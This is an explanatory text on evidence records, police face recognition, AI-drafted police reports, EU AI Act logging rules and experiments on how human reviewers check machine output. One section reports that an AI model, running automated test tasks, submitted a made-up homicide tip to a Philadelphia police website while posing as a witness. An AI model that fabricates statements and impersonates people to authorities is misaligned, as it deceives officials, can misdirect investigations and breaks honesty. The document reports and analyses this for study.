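The reviewer's log may show how long an account kept a candidate's photograph open. Four seconds makes a careful comparison unlikely, but four minutes wouldn't prove that one took place, because the reviewer could have been on the phone.

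A *hash* is a short string that a formula calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 64 characters from a file of any size, and changing a single pixel produces a different string. If an officer records the hash of the shop's video when collecting it, and an expert calculates the same string a year later, nobody has changed the file in the meantime. Someone could still have edited it before the officer arrived. A person who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can defeat the check, so somebody else should hold a copy of the hash.

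Logs need slightly more, because a dishonest administrator may want to remove an entry altogether. One answer is to link the entries:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *H* is the hashing formula and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash calculated after the previous entry. If an administrator deletes entry 40 from a log of 100, the hashes for the next 60 entries no longer match what the formula gives. The administrator could recalculate all 60, but the last one would differ from the final hash that an outside auditor already holds. The mismatch shows that someone tampered with the log, but it cannot restore the missing entry or reveal an event that the system never recorded.

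A *timestamp* is wrong if the clock that produced it is wrong. Daniel's alibi covers ten past two, but if the shop's clock was three hours off, he may have accounted for the wrong time. A hash wouldn't reveal the error, because it shows only whether the file has changed since the hash was made. When officers collect a recording, they can compare the recorder's clock with a reliable one and write down the difference. They also need to distinguish when the camera took a picture from when the alert arrived or when someone opened it.

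The *custody record* lists who held an item, when they passed it on and what they did to it. It should identify who brightened Daniel's still and where the unedited version is. All these protections concern what happened to a record after it was created, so they do not make its contents true.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A form submitted to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026 is an extreme example of a genuine record with false contents. The site, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, collects information from the public about unsolved killings. At 11.27 that evening, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in the form, pretending to be someone who "might have information about the case". The police gave this account in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

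*Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Nobody had asked it to mislead the police. The website kept a record of the tip and its classification as spam, and the tip never reached the unit that vets information for investigators.

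Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and stopped the automated testing. On 7 October it told the police where the submission had come from. The police searched the tip records only after that, found the entry and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

The police record could therefore show that a message existed and what the website had done with it, but it did not show that the supposed witness was software. A web server may keep the sender's network address, but that usually identifies a connection rather than the message's author. If the spam filter had let the message through, a detective could have wasted days looking for its author, even with the tip intact and properly stored. Only the developer had the records needed to connect the message to the test, and the developer had to be willing to disclose them.

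### The "identification" in Cleveland

The detective in *State v. Tolbert* had much more information than he gave the judge. On 14 February 2024 a street camera in Cleveland, Ohio, recorded a man shooting another man, who later died. The footage was too unclear to identify the gunman. Six days later, detectives watching live cameras saw a man whose build, hairstyle, clothing and walk resembled the gunman's go to a nearby shop. They took stills from the shop's video and sent them to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, a unit that shares intelligence between agencies.

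The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) recounts that the centre's Clearview AI search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. In its email, the centre called him a "likely match" based on similar facial features. In its report, it warned that the results were investigative leads, that detectives had to verify them independently, and that nobody should use them in a court filing.

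In his sworn application for a warrant to search Tolbert's flat, Detective Michael Legg wrote that, "utilizing the Fusion center", police had "received an identification" of the suspect. He did not mention face recognition, the other people's photographs or the warning. He also did not say clearly which video the centre had searched. It was footage of a man in a shop six days after the shooting, and only the detectives' own comparison connected him to the gunman. A judge reading the application could easily have concluded that somebody had recognised the gunman in the footage of the shooting.

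The ACLU describes the still as showing a man far from the camera and apparently looking away, but the copy in the court file is such a poor photocopy that the quality of the original is hard to judge. The surrounding footage also mattered, because Legg wrote that the gunman ran towards number 403, where Tolbert lived, while Tolbert's lawyers argued that video from that night showed the man entering and leaving number 363.

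Legg's application offered some corroboration by saying that Tolbert was on parole at the flat detectives were watching, although Tolbert's lawyers disputed that a state database showed this address. The ACLU's brief seems to go too far in treating the application as containing no independent confirmation. If the address was right, and nobody at the fusion centre had used it to choose Tolbert, it would be a remarkable coincidence for an unrelated man from a database of billions to live there. That helps show that Tolbert was the man in the shop, but it adds little to the claim that this man was the gunman.

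Police searched the flat and found a handgun and a black Adidas tracksuit, among other things. In January 2025 the trial judge excluded the evidence, comparing the fusion centre's information to a tip from an anonymous informant. Prosecutors appealed, saying they probably could not win a conviction without it, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Cleveland police told the site that the fusion centre, not the police, had decided to use face recognition. Even if that is right, Legg chose the word "identification".

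The first appeal ended on 25 September 2025 without deciding whether the application had misled the judge. In *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) reversed the exclusion and returned the case because the trial judge had not made the necessary findings. The trial judge had to decide whether Legg had knowingly or recklessly included a false statement, which can mean a misleading omission. If so, he had to remove the false material and decide whether the rest still established *probable cause*, here a fair probability of finding evidence in the flat.

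Calabrese also sent back the question of an *undisclosed inference*. In an earlier Ohio case, *Castagnola*, a suspect had talked about looking up an address in court records. A detective guessed that the man had searched online, presented this as fact, and obtained a warrant for his computer. In Ohio courts, the argument for letting the judge test such an inference is stronger when it bears more directly on the judge's decision or rests on more complicated reasoning. Moving from "likely match" to "identification" seems likely to qualify on both counts.

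The trial court sided with Tolbert again, and prosecutors appealed a second time. That appeal was still open in April 2026, when the ACLU filed its brief. In June, Tolbert's lawyer, Brian Fallon, was still fighting the murder charge, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. *Tolbert* is therefore a weak precedent for either side.

Officers can leave out both doubts about the match and records that point away from the suspect. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), in a lawsuit over the wrongful arrest of a man named Dillon, alleges that an officer's warrant application omitted the poor quality of the searched image and the plate-reader results for Dillon's vehicles. His lawyers regard those results as evidence of innocence. A witness picked Dillon's photograph from a selection, but the complaint alleges that this witness had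 not seen the crime.

### When software drafts the report

The Cleveland detective wrote the misleading sentence himself, but some police forces now use generative AI to draft reports that judges read. In November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a drink-driving suspect because he could not determine probable cause from an AI-drafted report.

The trooper's report described a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour, the smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes and a failed eye-movement test. It ended with a notice that Truleo AI had assisted with the report and that all the facts came from the officer's account, but that original account was not in the file. According to ABC15, a Phoenix television station, Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether software had written the factual allegations. The man was released, but prosecutors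 later charged him.

Another order from Fenzel that month was more moderate. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, had arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance and used Draft One, a product that writes a narrative from body-camera audio. Fenzel rejected the felony allegation because the narrative did not show that the alleged victim had reason to fear imminent injury. According to ABC15, he found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he did not know how much the software had contributed. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county making such findings.

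Who wrote a report matters even if an officer has read it and sworn to it. Unlike the templates and supervisors' edits that already shape reports, a drafting program can supply a plausible detail that the officer never noticed, and the officer may then remember the event as the draft describes it. The officer's signature can't show whether the memory or the draft came first, though the recording, the original draft and the officer's edits might.

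Fenzel's orders could also discourage honesty. The trooper disclosed the software and lost the probable cause finding, while Legg did not mention the face search and got his warrant. Disclosure will work badly if a judge learns from it that something may be wrong but has no way to check.

Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had drafted fuller wording for police, while admitting that it did not know what judges wanted. An officer would declare that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid", for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that the officer had supplied and verified all the facts. This would be a doubtful description of Draft One, which writes the first version of a report from a recording, though it could suit a program that tidies up an officer's notes. Gilbert requires the officer to verify the information and a supervisor to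 approve the report, but neither check preserves what the software originally wrote.

Utah requires a report containing AI-generated text to carry a notice and the author's certification that they have checked it. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires more. A report must name the AI program and carry the officer's signed verification. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the program and which video or audio it drew on. A reader could answer most of Fenzel's questions from those records. They would not show what the officer remembered before reading the draft, which is a good reason to have officers write or dictate a short account first.

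### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some of these records compulsory for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many uses in policing and education. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most systems, it gives the purposes of the log, such as detecting risks and monitoring the system in use, but does not specify exactly what the log must contain.

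Article 12 is more precise about *remote biometric identification*, which includes searching for a stranger's face in a database. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Daniel would benefit from each of these, but the list does not expressly include the score, the threshold, the rejected candidates, the software version or the reviewer's reasons. The log also doesn't have to keep the input for a search that found nothing. If police tried five different stills and only the fifth returned Daniel as a candidate, the minimum log would contain the fifth still and the times of the other attempts, but an expert would want to see all five stills.

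Article 19 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough for Daniel, whom police arrested six weeks after the theft, but it could be too short for someone who first learns of a match when charged a year later. Article 26 also requires police to document in the relevant police file each use of face search on recorded footage.

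These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover police face searches and some exam monitoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most older systems until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

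### What passes to the officer with a record

A record can give an officer information that creates a duty to check further. The fusion centre warned Legg that Tolbert was a lead to investigate and told him to verify the match. Toledo police reprimanded Wilson for not making a check he could have made through his windscreen. "The computer said so" is a poor excuse for an officer who has such information, though whether it is also a poor legal defence depends on liability rules.

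The officer can check only the material they are sent. Comparing a photograph of the Range Rover with the entry "34 DTM" would not have revealed the missing digits. Whoever sends a flag therefore has to include the material most likely to expose a mistake. A plate alert needs the photograph, the software's reading and the full entry from the list of stolen plates, side by side. A face match needs at least the original still, the other leading candidates and the size of the database.

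A vendor can also avoid responsibility by sending everything. If it attaches a 300-page log to an urgent alert, it can later point out that the officer had the relevant line, even though nobody could have found it in time. The principal at Kenwood High School apparently missed the cancellation notice in a far shorter message. A short warning that stays in view would be more useful to an officer in a patrol car, and the investigator and the defence can get the full log later.

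An officer who is given a record still has no first-hand knowledge of how somebody else produced it, and did not make the earlier decisions that led to the alert. Wilson could answer for drawing his gun without checking the plate, but he could not explain why the software accepted a doubtful digit or why the alert reached him without a human check. The developer and the police department made those choices, and their reasons will not appear in a log unless somebody wrote them down.

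## How people check a machine's output, and how often they go wrong

A reviewer who has the original image and every candidate and score can still confirm the wrong person. Most people are poor at matching photographs of strangers, and learning a computer's answer changes how they judge the resemblance. Psychologists have measured both in controlled experiments, mostly with faces. Other researchers have run similar tests with written advice about job applicants, borrowers and teachers.

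### The reviewer's task

The reviewer who confirmed the match between the perfume thief and Daniel, the warehouse worker, first judged whether the still from the chemist's shop showed enough of the face to be useful. She compared it with each candidate's photograph, checking features such as the ears, the hairline and the shape of the nose. She also weighed the software's output, which ranked Daniel first with a score of 0.87. Then she decided whether to confirm Daniel, pick someone else or reject all the candidates, and recorded her decision and her reasons.

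In practice, she may not follow that order. If her screen first shows Daniel's photograph and score, she knows the software's result before she has looked closely at the still, and she may then look for reasons to agree with it as she compares the images.

She might also make the same mistake for different reasons. She may have been unable to tell the two faces apart, or she may have noticed the differences but gave the score more weight. The log would show "confirmed" in both cases. Experiments can separate these reasons by changing only what people see.

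### Choosing a face from a list

The test closest to her job comes from the Australian Passport Office, which uses face-matching software to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. The software compares the new photograph with those of existing passport holders and displays the most similar. An officer then decides whether any of them shows the applicant.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this task with real passport photographs and lists of eight candidates. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring candidate with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Thirty-six students judged 300 lists each, with no time limit on any one list. Their answers were correct for 45 per cent of the adults, 41 per cent of the adolescents and 39 per cent of the children.

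The researchers then tested 24 passport officers who check such lists at work, 7 specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. Each person judged 180 lists, with up to 18 seconds for each. The officers were right 48 per cent of the time, as were the untrained people. The examiners were right 69 per cent of the time. Half the lists contained no match, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50 per cent without catching any fraud.

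The officers checked an average of 60 lists a day in their ordinary work, so they were practised at it. Their accuracy was unrelated to their years in the job, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

The task was difficult partly because the adults had aged almost ten years, on average, between their two photographs. The software also made it harder by searching more than a million photographs for the strangers who looked most like the applicant. People mistook these strangers for the applicant more readily than they had mistaken the hand-picked strangers in earlier experiments.

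The examiners missed genuine matches as often as everyone else. They did better because they chose the wrong person less often, the mistake that would lead to Daniel's arrest.

### A label beside the faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, isolated the effect of the computer's claim. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The rest rated twelve pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two also saw a label, "same person" or "different people". The researchers told one of these groups that the label came from a computer and the other that it came from a human.

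Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no useful information, but they still changed people's answers.

| Label beside the faces | Genuine matches accepted | False matches accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

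Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the labels misled people about some pairs and helped them with others. But the third column, which shows how often volunteers accepted false matches, matters to an innocent person. Volunteers accepted a quarter of the false matches when the faces were labelled "same person", compared with 17 per cent when they had the opposite label.

Were the volunteers looking less carefully, or demanding less resemblance? Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*. Let *H* be the proportion of genuine matches that people accept and *F* the proportion of false ones. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then

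*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The quantity *d′* measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, and *c* measures how much resemblance they require before they accept a match. With the "different" label, *d′* was 1.38 and *c* was 0.27. With the "same" label, *d′* was 1.24, a difference within the margin of error, but *c* fell to 0.05. The volunteers distinguished the faces about equally well under both labels, but they required less resemblance to accept a match when the label was "same". Telling reviewers to look harder may therefore do little about this error.

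An earlier experiment suggested the same effect. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people labels from a fictitious system that was right on only 60 per cent of face pairs. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), people followed the labels even though they had been told to ignore them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that labels swayed people more when masks covered part of the faces.

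Hua and colleagues simulated a more accurate system, closer to what a buyer would expect. It was right on 72 of 78 pairs, and they told their 129 American volunteers how accurate it was. The volunteers answered each pair themselves, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 79 per cent.

In the published counts, volunteers switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong, or about eleven corrections for each new mistake. Switching improved accuracy overall, but each of the 138 mistakes replaced a correct answer. Volunteers were most likely to switch to a wrong answer when they had only been guessing, doing so on a third of the relevant pairs, compared with 7 per cent when they had been definitely sure.

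The newer study confirms that people adopt a computer's errors, but shows that a fairly accurate computer can still improve their performance overall.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

Outside face matching, the evidence for automation bias is less consistent. In two experiments, people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first group followed the prediction no more readily than the second, so the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias.

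That conclusion depends on the definition of automation bias. If it means deferring to a machine more than to a person, the Maryland volunteers did not show it either, since the human labels influenced them just as much as the computer's. But they did let a machine's output override their own view of the evidence, which is automation bias in a broader sense, and the sense that matters more for someone facing arrest.

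The second teacher experiment also tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. This pattern did not appear when the experiment was later repeated with Dutch civil servants. The effect is therefore plausible, but it may not apply to every official.

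The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether people correct discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

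One group had no advice. A second received grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third received grades from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned the second group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without advice, they tended to favour women. With advice from the generic model, which favoured men, they began to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

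The same professionals "largely ignored AI advice", according to EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit behind the study. Even when one applicant's overall grade was far higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following the model throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to accept a computer's advice, rather than automation bias.

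Both findings can be true because a weak influence adds up over many decisions. The professionals with the generic model made 5,724 choices in total, and a slight influence in favour of men was enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Police reviewers may likewise reject many of the software's suggestions without filtering out its bias.

### People who reject good advice

The face studies have found the same reluctance. Hua's volunteers gave the correct final answer 79 per cent of the time, but the system they used was right 92 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. At least 1,300 of their roughly 2,100 final mistakes were on pairs that the system had judged correctly.

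Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a real system that made no errors on their 160 pairs of faces. They told 110 Londoners, in two groups, that it had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests, but nobody scored 100 per cent. In the group that answered questions about trust in AI, trust was unrelated to how well people used the system's answers. People who were better at matching faces by themselves also used the system's answers better.

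This may be partly because people and software find different faces alike. Mueller and colleagues asked another 111 people to rate the similarity of the same pairs, and these ratings correlated only moderately with the software's (about 0.5 for genuine matches). A reviewer who thinks two photographs plainly show different men will be reluctant, sometimes rightly, to accept the software's match.

### Causes that look alike in the log

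Reviewers would still make some errors if they never saw the computer's answer. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the fraudulent photographs.

The rarity of impostors is a separate cause of error, because people who keep seeing the same correct answer begin to expect it. In earlier research that Mueller and colleagues describe, people missed a quarter of impostors when half the pairs showed different people, but nearly half of them when only one pair in ten did.

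The direction of this effect depends on the job. A border officer sees mostly honest travellers and becomes more inclined to accept matches. Staff who review gun alerts, as in Baltimore County, see mostly harmless objects, so habit should push them towards cancelling alerts, and they may cancel one for a real gun. A district could reduce automation bias among its reviewers and still have this problem.

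Time pressure makes people worse at matching faces unaided, but its effect on how well they check a computer's answers is less clear. Hua and colleagues showed volunteers each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Volunteers changed their answer on 18 per cent of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 15 per cent of those they saw for ten. The researchers had predicted that hurried people would also accept more of the system's mistakes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. An earlier version with easier faces had found no significant effects.

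Long sessions also tire people. Fysh and Bindemann cite studies in which people became considerably worse at noticing when two faces were different over a single long session.

The last cause is the harm the reviewer would suffer from each kind of mistake. Suppose a school safety officer would suffer harm *m* from cancelling an alert for a real gun, and harm *f* from confirming an alert for a harmless object. It is safest for the officer to confirm whenever the probability of a gun is above *f* / (*f* + *m*). That threshold is tiny if the first mistake would end the officer's career and the second would lead to an awkward phone call.

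None of the face experiments tested this, because the volunteers lost nothing by agreeing or disagreeing. The nearest evidence comes from thirteen follow-up interviews in the Commission's study. The professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when the guidelines conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

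### Judging first, and showing the score

One possible remedy is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the computer's. Hua's volunteers did this and still adopted 138 wrong answers. However, they could not look at the photographs again after seeing the computer's answer, whereas a real reviewer usually could. The experiment also had no group that saw the computer's answer from the start, so it cannot show whether answering first made people less likely to adopt wrong answers.

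Judging first also leaves a record of the reviewer's own opinion. Daniel's lawyer would like to know whether the reviewer had marked him "probably a different person" before seeing the 0.87. It also lets someone combine the two opinions without either having influenced the other. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent human and computer judgements did better than either alone. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could do the combining.

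Hiding the computer's answer would prevent the bias, but reviewers would also lose the help of an accurate system. A milder option is to show the similarity score instead of just "match". Mueller and colleagues gave 54 people the score and 56 people only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally good at telling faces apart, and the computer helped both by similar amounts. But the group without scores became more inclined to answer "match", and so made more mistakes on the sixteen pairs that showed different people.

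People who saw the score also adjusted their confidence to it, moving towards the computer's answer when the score was far from the threshold and holding back when it was close. People who saw only the answer moved by the same amount regardless. The researchers ran the two versions as consecutive experiments and did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also rescaled the scores to put the threshold at 0.5 and explained what the scores meant, so an unexplained score, such as 0.87 or Omnilert's 90 per cent, might not help.

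### A second reviewer

The EU AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric matches, with exceptions. If both must approve a match and their errors are independent, a second reviewer would reduce the share of false matches confirmed. For example, if each reviewer confirms a quarter of false matches, as the volunteers did when the label read "same person", both will confirm about 6 per cent of them (0.25 × 0.25).

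Their errors will not be independent, since a face that fools one person tends to fool the next. If *p* is each reviewer's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both go wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions, both reviewers accept 16 per cent of false matches, compared with 25 per cent for one reviewer. But adding a second reviewer also causes more misses. If each accepts 72 per cent of genuine matches, both accept 62 per cent by the same formula.

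Consistent with this, Howard and colleagues describe research in which people matched faces better in pairs, but the improvement was smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. Those pairs worked together, but there seems to be a good reason to keep reviewers apart. A label from another person swayed the Maryland volunteers as much as a computer's label did, so a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed Daniel as a match is likely to accept weaker evidence. If both reviewers see his score, it can also influence them both.

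Reviewers do not always defer to an earlier check. The three officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert did so after Omnilert's own staff had approved the image.

### Planted tests, training and explanations

An organisation usually cannot tell which of its reviewers are accurate, because it seldom learns the truth about the cases they decide. Suppose one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, a figure that White and colleagues quote in their candidate-list study. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would meet a fraud about once every seven working days, and would not find out about any they missed.

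White and colleagues therefore suggest inserting known matches into the day's work. They did not test the idea, but it would clearly be useful for measuring reviewers' accuracy. A police force would also need to plant candidate lists that do not contain the right person, because wrongly confirming a stranger is the error that gets someone like Daniel locked up. The software would have to stop these test cases before anyone acted on them.

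One planted list in every 60 would give 100 results per reviewer in 100 working days. If a reviewer chose a stranger in 25 of them, the true rate would probably lie between about 17 and 33 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who should not be doing the job, but not to rank reviewers of similar ability.

Planted cases would also let reviewers learn how well they did. White and colleagues cite studies in which feedback improved face matching, whereas some training methods recommended by professional guidelines had no effect. The examiners' good results do not show how much training can help, since there were only seven examiners and they may have stayed in the work because they were good at it from the start. Because individual scores varied widely, choosing staff by test could be cheaper than training them. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018)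 describes a version of the candidate-list task designed for selecting staff.

Earlier research found that skilled examiners' advantage was clearest when they had longer to look and the images were good. A patrol officer with a blurred still on a phone lacks both the time and the image quality.

Explanations have the weakest support. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers reported an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The Commission's experiment had a similar result. Its screens broke each grade down by characteristic, and one example from the hiring task showed two plus signs for a male applicant and two minus signs for a female one. Participants could see that the generic model lowered women's grades, but it still influenced them. The breakdown may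 have helped a little, since no participants received grades without it for comparison.

Making reviewers answerable for their decisions may help more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), on decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores, cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias. If that holds for police reviewers, a duty to explain their decisions would improve the check as well as identify someone to question afterwards. The duty would have to cover both missed guns and false alarms, because reviewers who had to explain only the missed guns would have another reason to confirm detections.

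### From volunteers to working officers

An experiment can show that a label changes people's judgements, because researchers assign the labels at random, but it cannot establish a particular police force's error rate. Most of the volunteers were members of the public with nothing at stake. The passport study tested working officers on the kind of software they used every day, but half of its lists contained a match, far more than the officers would see at work.

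Laboratory experiments may make a computer's mistakes look easier to catch than they are in practice. In Howard's experiment, the incorrect labels appeared on both easy and hard pairs. Real systems tend to make mistakes on pairs that people also find difficult, according to research cited by Mueller and colleagues, so a reviewer will often make the same mistake as the software.

On the other hand, the volunteers had only two photographs to go on. A detective can check where a suspect was, and the officer in Toledo could have read the number plate in front of him. The Parliament Magazine article mentions British child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. Professionals who have information the software lacks can be much better reviewers than these experiments suggest, if they use that information.

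People may accept a machine's output even when the stakes are high. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the operators had accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

Direct comparisons of people, software and the two together are still rare in some fields. In recruitment, Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe studies comparing the fairness of all three as scarce. The economist Johannes Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use people to monitor AI only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular task. By that standard, a police force that searches shop footage would need to test its own reviewers on stills as poor as the ones they normally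 receive.

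## How much error human review removes

A reviewer who accepts only 2 per cent of false flags may sound reliable, but the accuracy of the flags she confirms also depends on how many false ones she receives. Suppose that *T* true flags and *N* false flags reach her, and that she accepts a share *a* of the true flags and a share *b* of the false ones. She confirms *aT* + *bN* flags altogether, and *bN* of these are wrong. The share of confirmed flags that are wrong is therefore

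*bN* / (*aT* + *bN*).

In an invented example, a chain of shops uses face-matching software to spot people it has banned. In one month the software sends a human reviewer 1,000 flags, 50 for banned people and 950 for other customers. She confirms 95 per cent of the true flags and 2 per cent of the false ones, which on average gives 47.5 true flags and 19 false ones. About 29 per cent of the flags she confirms are wrong.

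More than a quarter of the flags the chain's reviewer confirms are for the wrong person, even though the reviewer stops 98 per cent of false flags. The chain could truthfully advertise the 98 per cent figure, but a guard about to throw someone out needs to know how often confirmed flags are wrong.

The ratio of wrong to right confirmed flags separates the software's contribution from the reviewer's:

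*bN* / *aT* = (*N* / *T*) × (*b* / *a*).

The software sends the reviewer 19 false flags for every true one. Her review multiplies that ratio by 0.02 / 0.95, or about 1/47, which leaves 0.4 wrong flags for every right one. If better software sent her 500 true flags and 500 false ones, only about 2 per cent of the flags she confirmed would be wrong. The guard therefore learns little from hearing that a trained person confirmed a match, unless he also knows how often the software's flags are wrong.

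An error rate of 2 per cent is also optimistic for face comparisons. When the Maryland volunteers saw the label "same person", they accepted 72 per cent of genuine matches and 25 per cent of false ones. At those rates, a reviewer of the shops' 1,000 flags would confirm 36 true flags and about 238 false ones, so 87 per cent of the flags she confirmed would be wrong.

### What a second reviewer adds

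Suppose the chain hires a second, equally skilled reviewer and acts only when both accept a flag. If their errors are independent, they both accept 0.95² of the true flags and 0.02² of the false ones. That leaves about 45 true flags and 0.4 false ones, so under 1 per cent of the confirmed flags are wrong. But the chain now misses about five banned people a month, up from two or three with one reviewer.

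If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decisions, 29 per cent of the confirmed flags are still wrong, although each one now counts as checked by two people.

Most pairs of reviewers will fall in between, and even slight dependence matters. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.1, both on true flags and on false ones, nearly 5 per cent of confirmed flags are wrong, and with a correlation of 0.5 the share rises to 17 per cent.

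The chain could get some idea from its own records of whether the second reviewer judges independently. An independent reviewer would reject about 21 of the 66 or 67 flags that the first had confirmed, whereas one who copied the first reviewer's decisions would reject none. A very low rate of disagreement is therefore a warning sign, though it could also mean that the first reviewer had left few false flags to find. The chain could tell which by adding some known false flags to those it sends to the second reviewer.

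### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Road cameras in Queensland, Australia, photograph the front seats of passing vehicles, and software flags pictures that appear to show a driver holding a phone or someone without a seatbelt. Staff at the company that runs the cameras check the flagged pictures and send possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review each one before the office issues a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

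| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Assessments reviewed by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Potential offences reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

Only about 4 per cent of the assessments that reached a human ended in a fine. The other 96 per cent were not necessarily software errors, because the figures record reviewers' decisions and nobody independently established which drivers were holding phones. The company's reviewers also check image quality, so they may reject a picture of a real offence because it is blurred. The software also passes on doubtful cases by design. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the large number of reviews allows people to check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy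 improves.

The first row does not count drivers either, because the software can make more than one assessment from the same photograph.

The figures also do not show how many mistakes the company's reviewers made. Suppose that 130,000 of the 2.7 million assessments they saw showed real offences. If the reviewers accepted 95 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the rest, they would send the revenue office about 137,000 cases, of which about 10 per cent would be wrong. If instead there were only 60,000 real offences, and the reviewers accepted 95 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the rest, they would still send about 137,000 cases, but 58 per cent would be wrong.

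The revenue office's decisions give some evidence about which of these two possibilities is right. In the second scenario, staff who judged the pictures afresh and did it well would have rejected most of the wrong cases and issued far fewer than 114,000 fines. It is therefore reassuring that they issued fines in 83 per cent of cases, but only if they did not rely on the company's earlier decision.

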